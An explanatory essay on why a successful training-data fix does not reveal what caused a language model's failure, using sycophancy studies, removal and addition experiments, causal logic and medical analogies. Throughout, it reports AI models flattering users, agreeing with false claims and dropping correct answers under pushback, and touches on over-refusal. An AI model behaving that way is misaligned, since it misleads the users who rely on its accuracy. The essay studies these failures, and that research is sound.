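# Why curing an AI model's failure with added training data does not show what caused it

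## The inference in question and the training steps behind it

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often correct a fault in a model's behaviour by training it on examples of the behaviour they want. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot wrongly agrees. The developer trains the model on a few thousand examples in which an assistant politely disagrees with a mistaken user, and the chatbot stops agreeing with such claims. Someone on the team then concludes that the chatbot had learned to agree from people's ratings of its earlier answers, since raters like to hear that they are right. That may be true, but the new examples could have stopped the agreement whatever its cause, so their success is weak evidence that the ratings were responsible.

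People draw two conclusions from a repair like this one, and they often shift between them. The first is that something in the training mix (all the data a model is trained on in a given stage) caused the failure, in this case the ratings. The second is that the chatbot agreed because it had no examples of polite disagreement, which the developer later supplied. Either could be true without the other. The ratings might have been sound and the mix merely short on disagreement, or the ratings might have favoured agreement so strongly that a mix of ordinary breadth could not offset them. Both conclusions could also be wrong if the habit came from somewhere else, such as the ordinary text on which the model first learned language. In every case, the developer would have seen the agreement stop after adding the examples.

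A fix can work without showing what caused the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company responded. It first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. Even if the new instructions reduced the flattery, that would not show that the model had flattered people because it lacked them. OpenAI then returned users to the earlier version of the model, which comes closer to removing the cause. But the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment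 was that the changes may have led to the sycophancy in combination, and undoing them all at once could not show what each had contributed.

### Training in stages

Suspect data can come from any stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and code are public. It reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the 100 billion tokens, so this training overlaps with later stages.

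Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example prompts paired with good answers, which people or existing models have written. Preference training comes next and uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the standard form set out in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the reward model learns to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

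The word "ratings" can mislead, because the labels need not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that in 125,000 of the preference pairs for Olmo 3, the chosen answer is whatever a large model wrote and the rejected answer is whatever a much smaller model wrote.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in its training. The Olmo 3 team released checkpoints from every stage, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence of stages for a newer model, also with a checkpoint for each. Outsiders can use these checkpoints to investigate when a behaviour first appears.

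Two behaviours, sycophancy and refusal, will come up often. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request. Developers want the model to refuse when someone asks for help with a crime, but not when a harmless question merely sounds like such a request. Raters also differ in how they judge refusals. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points in public votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. By contrast, the crowdworkers behind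 an Anthropic dataset tended to prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests.

### What depends on the diagnosis

The ratings could plausibly have caused the failure. If raters favour answers that accept the user's premise, a reward model can learn a general rule that agreement is good, and training against that reward then strengthens the model's tendency to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy rises when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers the model would already give.

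Whether this happened in any particular model is a separate question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured raters' preference for agreement in three datasets and found it modest. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right, but among Chatbot Arena voters it reached 23.4 points on invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

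Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, object that people repeat the ratings explanation far more often than they test it. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive checkpoints of three open models. The SFT checkpoints already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy score found after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. They trace sycophancy mainly to pretraining and SFT. They acknowledge that human ratings may still have had an indirect influence, because a sizable part of the SFT data came from frontier models that had themselves gone through preference training.

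Blank and colleagues studied one of the same models, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and came to nearly the opposite view. When the user objected to a correct multiple-choice answer, the model abandoned it 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. On the closest of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, which used mathematical and medical questions and a series of escalating rebuttals, the model's score rose only from 60.5% after SFT to 63.8% after DPO. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from how the two studies measured the behavior. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, attribute much of the older dispute to a similar difference in measures. Across 13 checkpoints, they found that every base model deferred to a claim placed in the prompt, but that dropping a stated answer under a bare objection was largely absent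 from the base models and present in every later checkpoint, including SFT.

Training recipes differ too. In Tülu 3, another open model, all three teams found that DPO slightly lowered the rate of giving in to objections. Preference data can therefore be roughly the right explanation for one model and the wrong one for another, and a developer who picks the wrong explanation will work on the wrong data.

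Identifying the right training stage is not enough to show what to change in it. Blank and colleagues found no overtly sycophantic examples to delete from Olmo 3's preference data. Only 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking the model to update something it had missed. Filtering out up to 60,000 examples with a data-attribution method had little effect. But when they reversed the labels on the pairs written by the large and small models, training produced a sycophancy rate of 0.6%, against 35% with the original labels. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and training on the contrast between their answers passed that difference on to Olmo 3. Changing which models wrote the answers would therefore have been more useful than deleting examples, but this would not have been apparent from reading the examples one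 at a time.

The cause also affects whether the failure will return. Training the chatbot to disagree politely about geography might only hide a general habit of agreeing, which would then reappear in situations the examples did not cover, perhaps in a long conversation or when the model is carrying out a task for the user. This is symptom suppression, in which the failure stops appearing in the usual tests but its cause remains in the model. If the chatbot had only lacked examples of the right behaviour, the failure would be less likely to return.

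Expectations for stronger models also depend on the cause. A gap in the examples might close without much effort as models generalise better, but a pull towards agreement that comes from the training signal could grow, because optimising a flawed score harder tends to produce more of the flaw. The Olmo 3 result adds to this concern because larger and more capable models were often more sycophantic in Blank and colleagues' tests, and a developer is likely to pick those models to write the preferred answers.

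### Ways to change the data

The most direct response to suspect data is to remove it and train again. This is a removal test if the new run has the same starting point and nothing else changes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did something similar with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained models from scratch with and without the documents that a filter had flagged, keeping the total amount of training equal. The stricter filter flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models trained on filtered data lacked the knowledge but kept their general abilities.

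A developer can also keep the examples and change what they reward, by rewriting the answers or switching the labels. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Chatbot Arena votes, which often favoured unsafe answers over refusals, and tested how often it scored safe answers highest. It did so 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After they flipped the labels on the 1,000 most strongly affected pairs, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Relabelling removes the original training signal and adds the opposite one at once, so the developer cannot tell from a good result which change caused the improvement.

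A third option is to leave the suspect data in place, add corrective data to the mix and train again. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that added text describing well-behaved AI systems. After identical later training, the model pretrained on the mix with this added text gave misaligned answers in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on the unfiltered mix.

Training the finished model further on corrective data, either alone or in a mixture, takes the least compute and is the method used in the opening example. This and retraining on an enlarged mix are both addition tests, because they check whether the failure goes away when corrective data is added.

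Some remedies leave the examples unchanged and alter how training uses them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) discusses data filtering alongside such methods. In one, the developer subtracts a score for the unwanted trait from the reward. In another, the developer asks for the trait in the training prompt, so that the model is less likely to show it when the prompt is absent.

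### Retraining and further training

A model given further training on corrective examples and a model retrained without the suspect data may pass the same tests, but they were trained differently. Further training starts from parameters that the suspect data has already shaped, and the corrective examples change those parameters without undoing the earlier steps one by one. Retraining without the suspect data leaves those steps out. Retraining with corrective data added to the mix does not, because the suspect data is still there and the model learns from both together instead of one after the other.

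Machine unlearning is the attempt to delete the influence of particular data from a finished model. The goal that further training would have to meet is called retrain equivalence. It holds when the average squared difference between the updated model's predictions and those of a model trained from scratch without the data, taken over a set of test inputs, is within a small tolerance. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) showed why a large class of methods cannot guarantee retrain equivalence.

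Their argument depends on the order of training. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model on the same four datasets, with the safety data in first, second, third or fourth place, then used the same procedure to make each copy unlearn the safety data. The copies diverged within a few steps. The drop in their accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by over 20% depending on the order, and the safety data was slowest to unlearn when the model had only just learned it. For a simplified linear model, they proved that two versions trained in opposite orders move apart exponentially during unlearning, so at most one of them can stay close to the retrained target. The proof covers methods that use only the data to be forgotten, so it does not apply directly to training on corrective examples. But the same update can have different effects on models with different training histories, and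 this fact, on which the proof rests, applies to corrective training too.

That difference persists even when models behave alike. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared checkpoints that had seen different text at the end of pretraining but, after SFT, performed alike in instruction following, refusals and general capability. The checkpoints diverged when they were given the same further training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found something similar in networks trained on classification tasks. Their internal representations still reflected their earlier training after long periods under the same later conditions.

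O'Brien and colleagues tested the practical difference more harshly by trying to train the dangerous knowledge back in. The models that had never seen the filtered documents resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The study only covered knowledge, though, and a disposition such as sycophancy may behave differently because a model could learn it from many kinds of text.

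Developers still prefer further training mainly because it takes less time and computing power than retraining without the suspect data. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the base model took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 processors, and that the later stages took about nine. Checkpoints make some removal tests much less demanding. A developer who suspects the preference data can return to the SFT checkpoint and repeat only the training that came after it. If the suspect text is scattered throughout pretraining, the developer has to start again from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did with models of 6.9 billion parameters.

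## What removing data and adding data can each show

Retraining without the suspect data is worth the extra expense only if it answers a question that adding corrective data leaves open. The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" help separate the questions. Suspect data was necessary for a failure if leaving it out and changing nothing else would have prevented the failure. Data is sufficient for a result if adding it and changing nothing else brings about the result.

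Whether a dataset is necessary or sufficient for a failure depends on the rest of the training. Ten thousand flattering answers might make a model flatter its users when the rest of the fine-tuning mix is small, but make no difference among ten million other examples. They might be enough under one training method but not another, or only when the model sees them last. "The ratings were necessary" therefore means that this model, trained with this mix and this method, would not have agreed with mistaken users if the developer had left the ratings out.

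Researchers in training data attribution, who try to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, treat the same comparison as their ideal. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines the contribution of a set of examples as the change in the model's error on a test question after removing the set and retraining "under the same procedure". Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the result depends on what else is held fixed. Some methods reshuffle the data and retrain to measure an example's effect across many possible runs. Others measure its effect in the run that actually produced the model. The answers can differ because data seen later in training has more influence, and Biderman and colleagues say researchers often confuse the two. The effect across runs is what a developer needs when planning the next model,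 but explaining why a released model misbehaved requires knowing the effect in that model's own run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends deciding what to measure before choosing how to estimate it.

### Three questions and the experiments that answer them

A removal test shows whether the suspect data was necessary for the failure. Adding the suspect data to the training of a clean model, meaning one that does not already show the failure, shows whether that data is sufficient to produce it. The addition test, in which the developer adds corrective data instead, shows whether the corrective data is sufficient to remove the failure. In the example of the chatbot and the Great Wall, the developer ran only the addition test.

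Removal tests and addition tests both use what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. The encyclopedia entry *Mill's Methods of Induction* describes this as comparing a case where something happens with a case where it does not, when the two cases share every circumstance but one. The conclusion is about the circumstance that differs, which in an addition test is the corrective data, because the suspect data is present in both cases. Mill introduced his methods in *A System of Logic* with the simplifying assumption that each effect has a single cause, so results can be harder to interpret when causes act jointly or can substitute for one another.

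A removal test needs a comparison with random removal, because taking out any data might harm a model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) made this comparison for an ability instead of a failure. It used checkpoints of two small language models, saved just before each became good at mathematics. One had begun training on web text and the other on code. Each then trained for another 600 steps with one kind of data missing. When the missing data was a random selection, the models solved an average of 129.5 and 160.5 of 200 test problems. Without worked examples, both solved none. Without traces of running code, they solved 135 and 160, about as many as after random removal. So worked examples were necessary for this ability, in these mixes and over these 600 steps, and code traces were not. Removing basic arithmetic facts lowered the scores by 16.5 and 7 problems compared with random removal.

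In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) both removed and added data to test the hypothesis that a model learns a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from documents that mention both Paris and France. They returned to early checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, replaced such documents in the next stretch of pretraining with unrelated ones, and ran that stretch again. The model did worse on the facts it had originally learned there, but its accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents.

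Nadkarni and colleagues also moved documents that mentioned both terms from a later stretch of pretraining into an earlier one. The model then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. These documents therefore helped the model learn, but were neither necessary nor sufficient for all of the learning. They stress that something can cause a behaviour without being its only cause, and that removing it may not end the behaviour. Likewise, suspect data can make a failure worse without being necessary for it.

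### Where the argument goes wrong

The inference from a successful repair to a cause can be written out in four steps:

1. The model failed after training on a mix that contained the suspect data and lacked the corrective data.
2. When the developer added the corrective data and changed nothing else, the failure went away.
3. If data that opposes what the suspect data teaches makes a failure go away, then the suspect data caused the failure.
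4. So the suspect data caused the failure.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations and may be accurate. The argument depends on step 3, which people rarely state and which is false. Suppose a single score measures a model's tendency to fail, and the model fails whenever the score is above 0. The score is the sum of what the suspect data contributes, what the corrective data contributes, and a base that stands for everything else in training. A developer might be working in either of these two worlds.

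| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | +2 |
| Contribution of the suspect data | +3 | 0 |
| Contribution of the corrective data, if added | −4 | −4 |
| Score after the original training | 2 | 2 |
| Score after adding the corrective data | −2 | −2 |
| Score after removing the suspect data instead | −1 | 2 |

In World A the chatbot learned to agree from the ratings, while in World B the habit came from elsewhere, perhaps from pretraining, and the ratings had no effect on it. In both worlds the developer sees the same failure, adds the same data and watches the score fall from 2 to −2. Steps 1 and 2 are true in both, but the conclusion is true only in World A. If the developer removes the suspect data instead, the failure disappears in World A, where the score falls to −1, but the score stays at 2 in World B.

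The addition test cannot separate the base, *b*, from the suspect data's contribution, *s*. If *c* is the corrective data's contribution, the original run gives *b* + *s* = 2 and the addition test gives *b* + *s* + *c* = −2. So *c* is −4, but *b* and *s* are known only as a sum. The suspect data might even have been reducing the failure, with *b* at 3 and *s* at −1, in which case removing it would make the model worse. A removal test measures *b* alone. If *b* is 0 or less, the suspect data was necessary for the failure. If *b* and *s* are both 1, removing the suspect data halves the score but the model still fails, much as Nadkarni and colleagues' models still learned many facts after the smaller removal.

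Whether the suspect data is sufficient to produce the failure depends on the model. Adding the data from World A to a clean model with a score of −1 raises the score to 2, so the model fails. Adding it to a model with a score of −5 raises the score only to −2, so the model does not fail. *Questions on causality and responsibility*, an article about a bacterial outbreak in Norway, explains the philosopher J. L. Mackie's term for this kind of cause. An INUS condition is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In World A the suspect data is not enough alone, because the base score must also be above −3. The two together are enough, but World B shows that a model can also reach a failing score without them.

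Training does not work by adding up scores, and the effect of one dataset can depend heavily on another. But the two worlds only have to show that the observations could be true and the conclusion false, and one possible case is enough for that. A successful repair can still be evidence, since some rival explanations may have implied that it would fail.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between repairing a failure and diagnosing it also matters in practice. Luo and colleagues wanted models to admit when a question has no known answer. They used influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example slightly more weight would change the model. For each of four open models, they selected the SFT examples that were estimated to discourage such admissions most. In one, the prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar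 "or not something you know", and the training answer compared them. The selected examples made up 2.5% of the data. Luo and colleagues then retrained each model from the same base, with the data in the same order.

Deleting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the prompts but replacing the answers with admissions of ignorance made the models admit ignorance more often, and generally worked better than rewriting randomly chosen examples in the same way. Someone who saw only the effect of rewriting might easily have blamed the original answers, even though deleting them did little. A strong response to new answers is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the old ones. Confident answers in general may still have caused the failure, because the remaining 97.5% of the data could have contained many more that taught the same habit. Luo and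 colleagues found a similar contrast between deleting and rewriting when they applied the method to refusals of unsafe requests.

### When missing data counts as a cause

The other common conclusion is that the chatbot agreed because it had no examples of polite disagreement. In both worlds, the original mix lacked this corrective data, and the model would have behaved well if the mix had included it. The absence of the data was therefore a necessary condition of the failure, but because this is true in both A and B, it does not help the developer tell which world they are in. The absence of any other change that would have lowered the score enough, such as adding a different useful dataset or penalising agreement in the reward, was also a necessary condition.

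Biderman and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the underlying bias in place. The earlier pictures would have been different if the prompts had included those words, but hardly anyone would say that the model drew white men because users had left those words out.

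Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of profligate causes. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) illustrates it with Sam, who goes away for the weekend after Mary agrees to water Sam's plant. Mary forgets and the plant dies. Her failure to water it seems to have caused its death. But the plant would also have lived if George Bush had watered it, and nobody wants to say that he caused its death. A similar problem arises with things that are present, not only with omissions. Baltimore (2011) quotes the philosopher Peter Menzies on a smoker who develops lung cancer. The smoker would not have developed it without lungs, but it would be absurd to call having lungs the cause.

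Sarah McGrath proposed an answer that many later authors have taken up. In her account, an omission causes an effect if the effect would not have happened without the omission and the omitted thing would have been a normal way to prevent it. Mary's watering would have been normal because she had promised to do it. According to *Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen, 2022), what is normal can depend on what usually happens, what people ought to do, local customs, and how a thing works when it functions properly. An alarm clock ought to go off, so its failure to ring can cause someone to be late.

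Henne and colleagues tested whether people judge omissions this way. In one story about an invented ball game, a player did not warn a teammate about an opponent, who then knocked the teammate out. When the rules allowed the warning, 72% of participants agreed that the silence had caused the teammate to go out. When the rules forbade it, 24% agreed, although a warning would have made the same difference in both versions. In another story, a machine broke down because neither of two workers had oiled it. Participants blamed the second worker's omission 92% of the time when that worker was the official backup and 21% of the time when nobody expected them to add oil.

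By this standard, missing training data is sometimes a cause. Suppose a developer had trained every earlier model with examples of polite disagreement, and a software error left them out of the latest one. We could naturally and correctly say that the model agrees with mistaken users because the examples are missing. If nobody had thought of writing such examples until the failure appeared, calling their absence the cause would be closer to blaming Bush for the plant. This standard is awkward for anyone studying training, because leaving out a kind of corrective data becomes abnormal as more developers adopt it. The same omission then changes from a background condition into a cause, even though the way the model learns hasn't changed. Norms can help us decide whether a developer made a mistake, but they do little to explain where the habit of agreeing came from.

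Judgments about what is normal can also rule out absences that matter. Vaassen's example is a revolver, in which a part called the sear holds back the hammer until someone pulls the trigger. The gun fires because the sear stops blocking the hammer. The sear is supposed to move, so this absence is normal, but it is still a step in the firing. McGrath's definition can handle revolvers that the shooter cocks by hand, because there the sear is a normal way to keep the gun from firing. It has more trouble with double-action revolvers, where pulling the trigger both cocks and releases the hammer, so the sear could block a shot only by malfunctioning. Similarly, a training pipeline's filter for hostile conversations might also delete many in which an assistant contradicts a user. The filter would be working as designed, but an engineer would still want to know that it had removed the data that kept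 the model from agreeing too much.

Botterill and Lavelle (2013), in *The Absent Relata Problem*, recommend starting from contrasts and also investigating the processes that actually produce the effect. This suits training data better, because the contrast makes the question precise. If we ask why this model agreed when its predecessor did not, and the two mixes differ only in that the new one lacks the disagreement examples, the answer is that those examples are missing. If we ask why the model agrees at all instead of checking the claim, the answer has to include the ratings in World A and something in the base in World B, whatever the mix lacked.

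Sometimes an absence is the natural explanation because of how the underlying process works. *Mill's Methods of Induction* describes people with the same disease who differ in diet, living conditions and much else, but who have all gone a long time without fresh fruit or vegetables. It makes sense to call this lack the cause because fresh food contains something the body needs. The same may apply to a model that refuses clumsily because it has never seen a good refusal, but not to one that has learned a tendency to agree, even if the same few thousand examples would repair both.

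### Necessary and sufficient as probabilities

The scores in the two worlds are fixed, but the results of real training vary. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of pretraining from the same checkpoint, with the data in the same order. They attribute this to noise from spreading the work across many processors, and they ran each version of their experiments several times to allow for it. If a failure appears in some runs but not others, it makes more sense to ask how likely it is that the suspect data was necessary.

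The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave definitions for this purpose, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state and develop. Let X stand for the presence of the suspect data and Y for the failure. The probability of necessity is

PN = P(Y would be false if X were false | X is true and Y is true).

The bar means "given that". In plain words, PN is the share of failing runs with the suspect data that would not have failed without it. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, which applies the idea to wildlife, gives the reading that the outcome would not have happened "but for" the factor, even if it also required other things. The probability of sufficiency starts from the opposite kind of run:

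PS = P(Y would be true if X were true | X is false and Y is false).

The probability of sufficiency is the share of runs that did not fail without the suspect data but would have failed with it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that a run would fail with the data but not without it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still uses both definitions, along with that of the probability of necessity.

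Each definition asks what would have happened in a run that did not take place, so no one can simply count the answers. Tian and Pearl show that failure rates are enough under two assumptions. One is that runs with and without the suspect data were equally prone to fail for other reasons, which a developer can arrange by deciding at random which runs receive it. The other is that the suspect data never prevents a failure that would otherwise occur. If *p*₁ is the failure rate with the suspect data and *p*₀ the rate without it, then

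PN = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ and PS = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

Suppose 90% of runs fail with the data and 30% fail without it. PN is then 0.67 and PS is 0.86. If the data might sometimes prevent a failure, these rates no longer determine PN exactly, but Tian and Pearl's bounds place it between 0.67 and 0.78. PN and PS can differ widely. For a rare failure that appears in 10% of runs with the data and 1% without it, PN is 0.9 and PS is only 0.09. When such a failure occurs in a run with the data, the data was very probably necessary for it, but most runs that did not fail without the data would not have failed with it either.

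An addition test cannot estimate *p*₀, because every run in it contains the suspect data. It measures how often the model fails when both suspect and corrective data are present, and that rate appears in neither formula. However many times the developer repeats the repair, the suspect data's PN could still be anything from 0 to 1. It is 1 in World A and 0 in World B. The test does help to estimate the corrective data's probability of sufficiency. If adding the corrective data lowers the failure rate from 90% to 5%, and never causes a failure, then it would have repaired 94% of the runs that failed without it.

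Comparing models released by different companies is no substitute for a removal test. Models trained on human ratings tend to differ from other models in size, age and much of their remaining data, so it is hard to defend the assumption that they were equally prone to fail.

### What biologists mean by the same words

Biologists run similar experiments on genes and neurons, and they have argued about how to describe the results. In a knock-out experiment, they disable a gene and see whether a process still occurs. In an activation experiment, they increase the gene's activity and see whether the process occurs more than usual, or where it normally would not. Anderson and Sternberg (2019) explain in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* that geneticists call a gene necessary if disabling it stops the process and sufficient if activating it starts the process. Neuroscientists have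 adopted these terms for experiments that switch groups of neurons off and on.

Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that biologists use the phrase for the authority of formal logic without keeping its logical meaning. Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) reports that about 3,500 papers a year use the phrase, and gives the example of *eyeless*, a fruit fly gene often called necessary and sufficient for the retina to develop. Taken literally, that would mean a retina develops wherever the gene exists, which is false because other genes and factors must also be present. Yoshihara and Yoshihara argue that the strict standard has also done harm. A command neuron is defined as one that is necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour, and they say that researchers have wrongly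 excluded cells such as the Mauthner cell, which controls a fast escape reflex in fish. They suggest "indispensable and inducing" instead, and would prefer scientists to spell out the limits of each experiment.

Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use "necessary" and "sufficient" as shorthand for the results of two experiments, and that their colleagues understand this. Nobody who calls a gene sufficient thinks that its DNA alone would grow a retina in a test tube. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, an essay for the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay accepts that the need for a living body is obvious, but argues that activating the same neurons can also have different effects depending on the state of the rest of the brain, which the experimenter usually cannot see. The shorthand is therefore safest where everyone knows the conditions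 and they rarely change. Training mixes change from one model to the next, and companies seldom publish them in full, so claims about training data need their conditions stated.

Knock-out and activation experiments can lead to different conclusions about the same brain region. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a region involved in memory. Several studies had concluded that it was not necessary for retrieving memories, which could have led researchers to overlook that activating it was sufficient to bring a memory back. Those studies showed only that the brain could retrieve memories without the region under the conditions they tested.

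When a geneticist calls a gene both necessary and sufficient, both words refer to the same gene. Similarly, a developer who removes the suspect data and then adds it to a clean model tests the same data both ways. A developer who adds corrective data is testing different data, and combining that result with a suspicion about the original data does not make a matching pair of tests. A dataset is also more like a group of neurons than a single gene. Anderson and Sternberg concede that when researchers switch a whole group of neurons off and on, one subset might account for the first result and another for the second. Likewise, the examples that make a dataset necessary for a failure may not be the ones that would produce the failure in a clean model.

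Varying the amount of suspect data can also distinguish causes that permit a process from causes that drive it. A car needs petrol to run, but filling a half-full tank does not make it go faster, while pressing the accelerator does. Disabling either one stops the car, so removal alone cannot tell the two kinds of cause apart. Ordinary conversations in a training mix may be like petrol. Without them a model might never learn to hold a conversation, and so could not flatter anyone, but this would not mean that the conversations had taught it to flatter. If the model flatters more as a developer adds suspect data and keeps the rest of the mix the same, the data is doing more than making conversation possible.

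## When a successful remedy is evidence about the cause

An addition test cannot prove what caused a failure, but its result can make one explanation more probable than another. Doctors reason the same way when they infer what is wrong with a patient from the treatment that helped, which they call *ex juvantibus*, Latin for "from the things that help". In *Diagnosis using “test of treatment”*, Glasziou, Rose and colleagues (2009) regard this as a legitimate diagnostic test if one diagnosis is already highly probable, the treatment works for most people who have the condition, and doctors can measure the response soon afterwards.

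Since 1937 doctors have tested for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, with drugs that briefly strengthen the signals from nerves to muscles. A quick return of strength is good evidence for the disease because the drug should do much less for weakness with other causes. The drug works by raising the level of acetylcholine, the chemical that carries the signal, but the patient's recovery doesn't show that they lacked it. Most patients have enough acetylcholine and are weak because their immune systems attack the receptors that detect it.

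### Aspirin and antidepressants

*Serotonin and Depression* (Lacasse and Leo, 2005) points out that aspirin cures headaches, but this does not prove that headaches come from too little aspirin in the brain. It is the same mistake to conclude that a chatbot agreed with false claims because it lacked the training examples that later cured it.

Lacasse and Leo were writing about depression. In 1967, the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen proposed that too little activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, might cause it. Much of the evidence was that antidepressants had strengthened serotonin's effects in animal experiments. Coppen warned that the drugs' actions might be unrelated to what causes most depression, as Jauhar, Cowen and Browning point out in *Fifty years on* (2023). Advertisers of a later group of antidepressants, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors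 (SSRIs), were less careful. One told viewers that depression may be due to a chemical imbalance and that Zoloft "works to correct this imbalance".

Lacasse and Leo object that people cited the success of SSRIs as evidence of a serotonin deficiency because nobody had shown one directly. That success would be strong evidence if depression responded only to drugs that act on serotonin. But in randomised trials, bupropion and reboxetine, which have little effect on serotonin, worked as well as SSRIs, and in another trial exercise worked as well as an SSRI. When Irving Kirsch and colleagues pooled published and unpublished drug trials, placebos produced about 80% of the response that antidepressants did. Lacasse and Leo contrast this with insulin deficiency, where placebos have no comparable effect. The US drug regulator had also approved SSRIs for eight different diagnoses, and a shortage of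 one chemical seems unlikely to cause them all.

Serotonin may still play a part in depression, and experiments that lower it are more informative. In the most common kind, which Jauhar and colleagues describe, volunteers take a mixture of amino acids that lacks tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin. The tryptophan in their blood falls by about 80% within hours. Healthy people without obvious risk factors do not become significantly sadder, but people who have recovered from depression and are no longer in treatment do. Jauhar and colleagues conclude that low serotonin is neither necessary nor sufficient for depression, but that it can bring on a relapse in vulnerable people.

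Researchers still disagree about whether the wider evidence shows that low serotonin causes depression. Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *The serotonin theory of depression*, examined existing reviews of six kinds of research, including blood measurements, brain imaging and genetics, and found no consistent evidence that it does. A reply, *A leaky umbrella has little value*, calls that conclusion overstated and accuses the review of selective reporting. The dispute is mainly about measurements and experiments on the serotonin system. The success of SSRIs cannot settle it because, as Moncrieff and colleagues note, the drugs might also work through an amplified placebo effect or by blunting emotions in general.

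### How much a success should count

Bayes' rule gives the exact weight of a successful remedy. Let H be the hypothesis that the ratings caused the chatbot's agreement, and let R be the observation that the remedy worked. Then

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / [P(R | H) × P(H) + P(R | not H) × P(not H)].

P(H) is the probability the developer gave the hypothesis before trying the remedy, and P(H | R) is the probability it deserves after the remedy works. Suppose the developer starts at 50% and expects the remedy to work 90% of the time if the ratings were the cause and 80% of the time if they were not. Then P(H | R) is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, so the developer learns almost nothing about the cause from the remedy's success. If the remedy would have worked only 20% of the time under the other explanations, P(H | R) is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

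Although the 90% is the same in both cases, the ratio between the two success rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.125 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. In the two worlds of the previous section, the corrective data was certain to work either way, so the ratio was 1 and the success should not have changed anyone's opinion about the cause.

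The hypothesis's initial probability also matters. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises a probability of 10% to only 33%, so Glasziou and colleagues reserve the method for diagnoses that are already highly probable.

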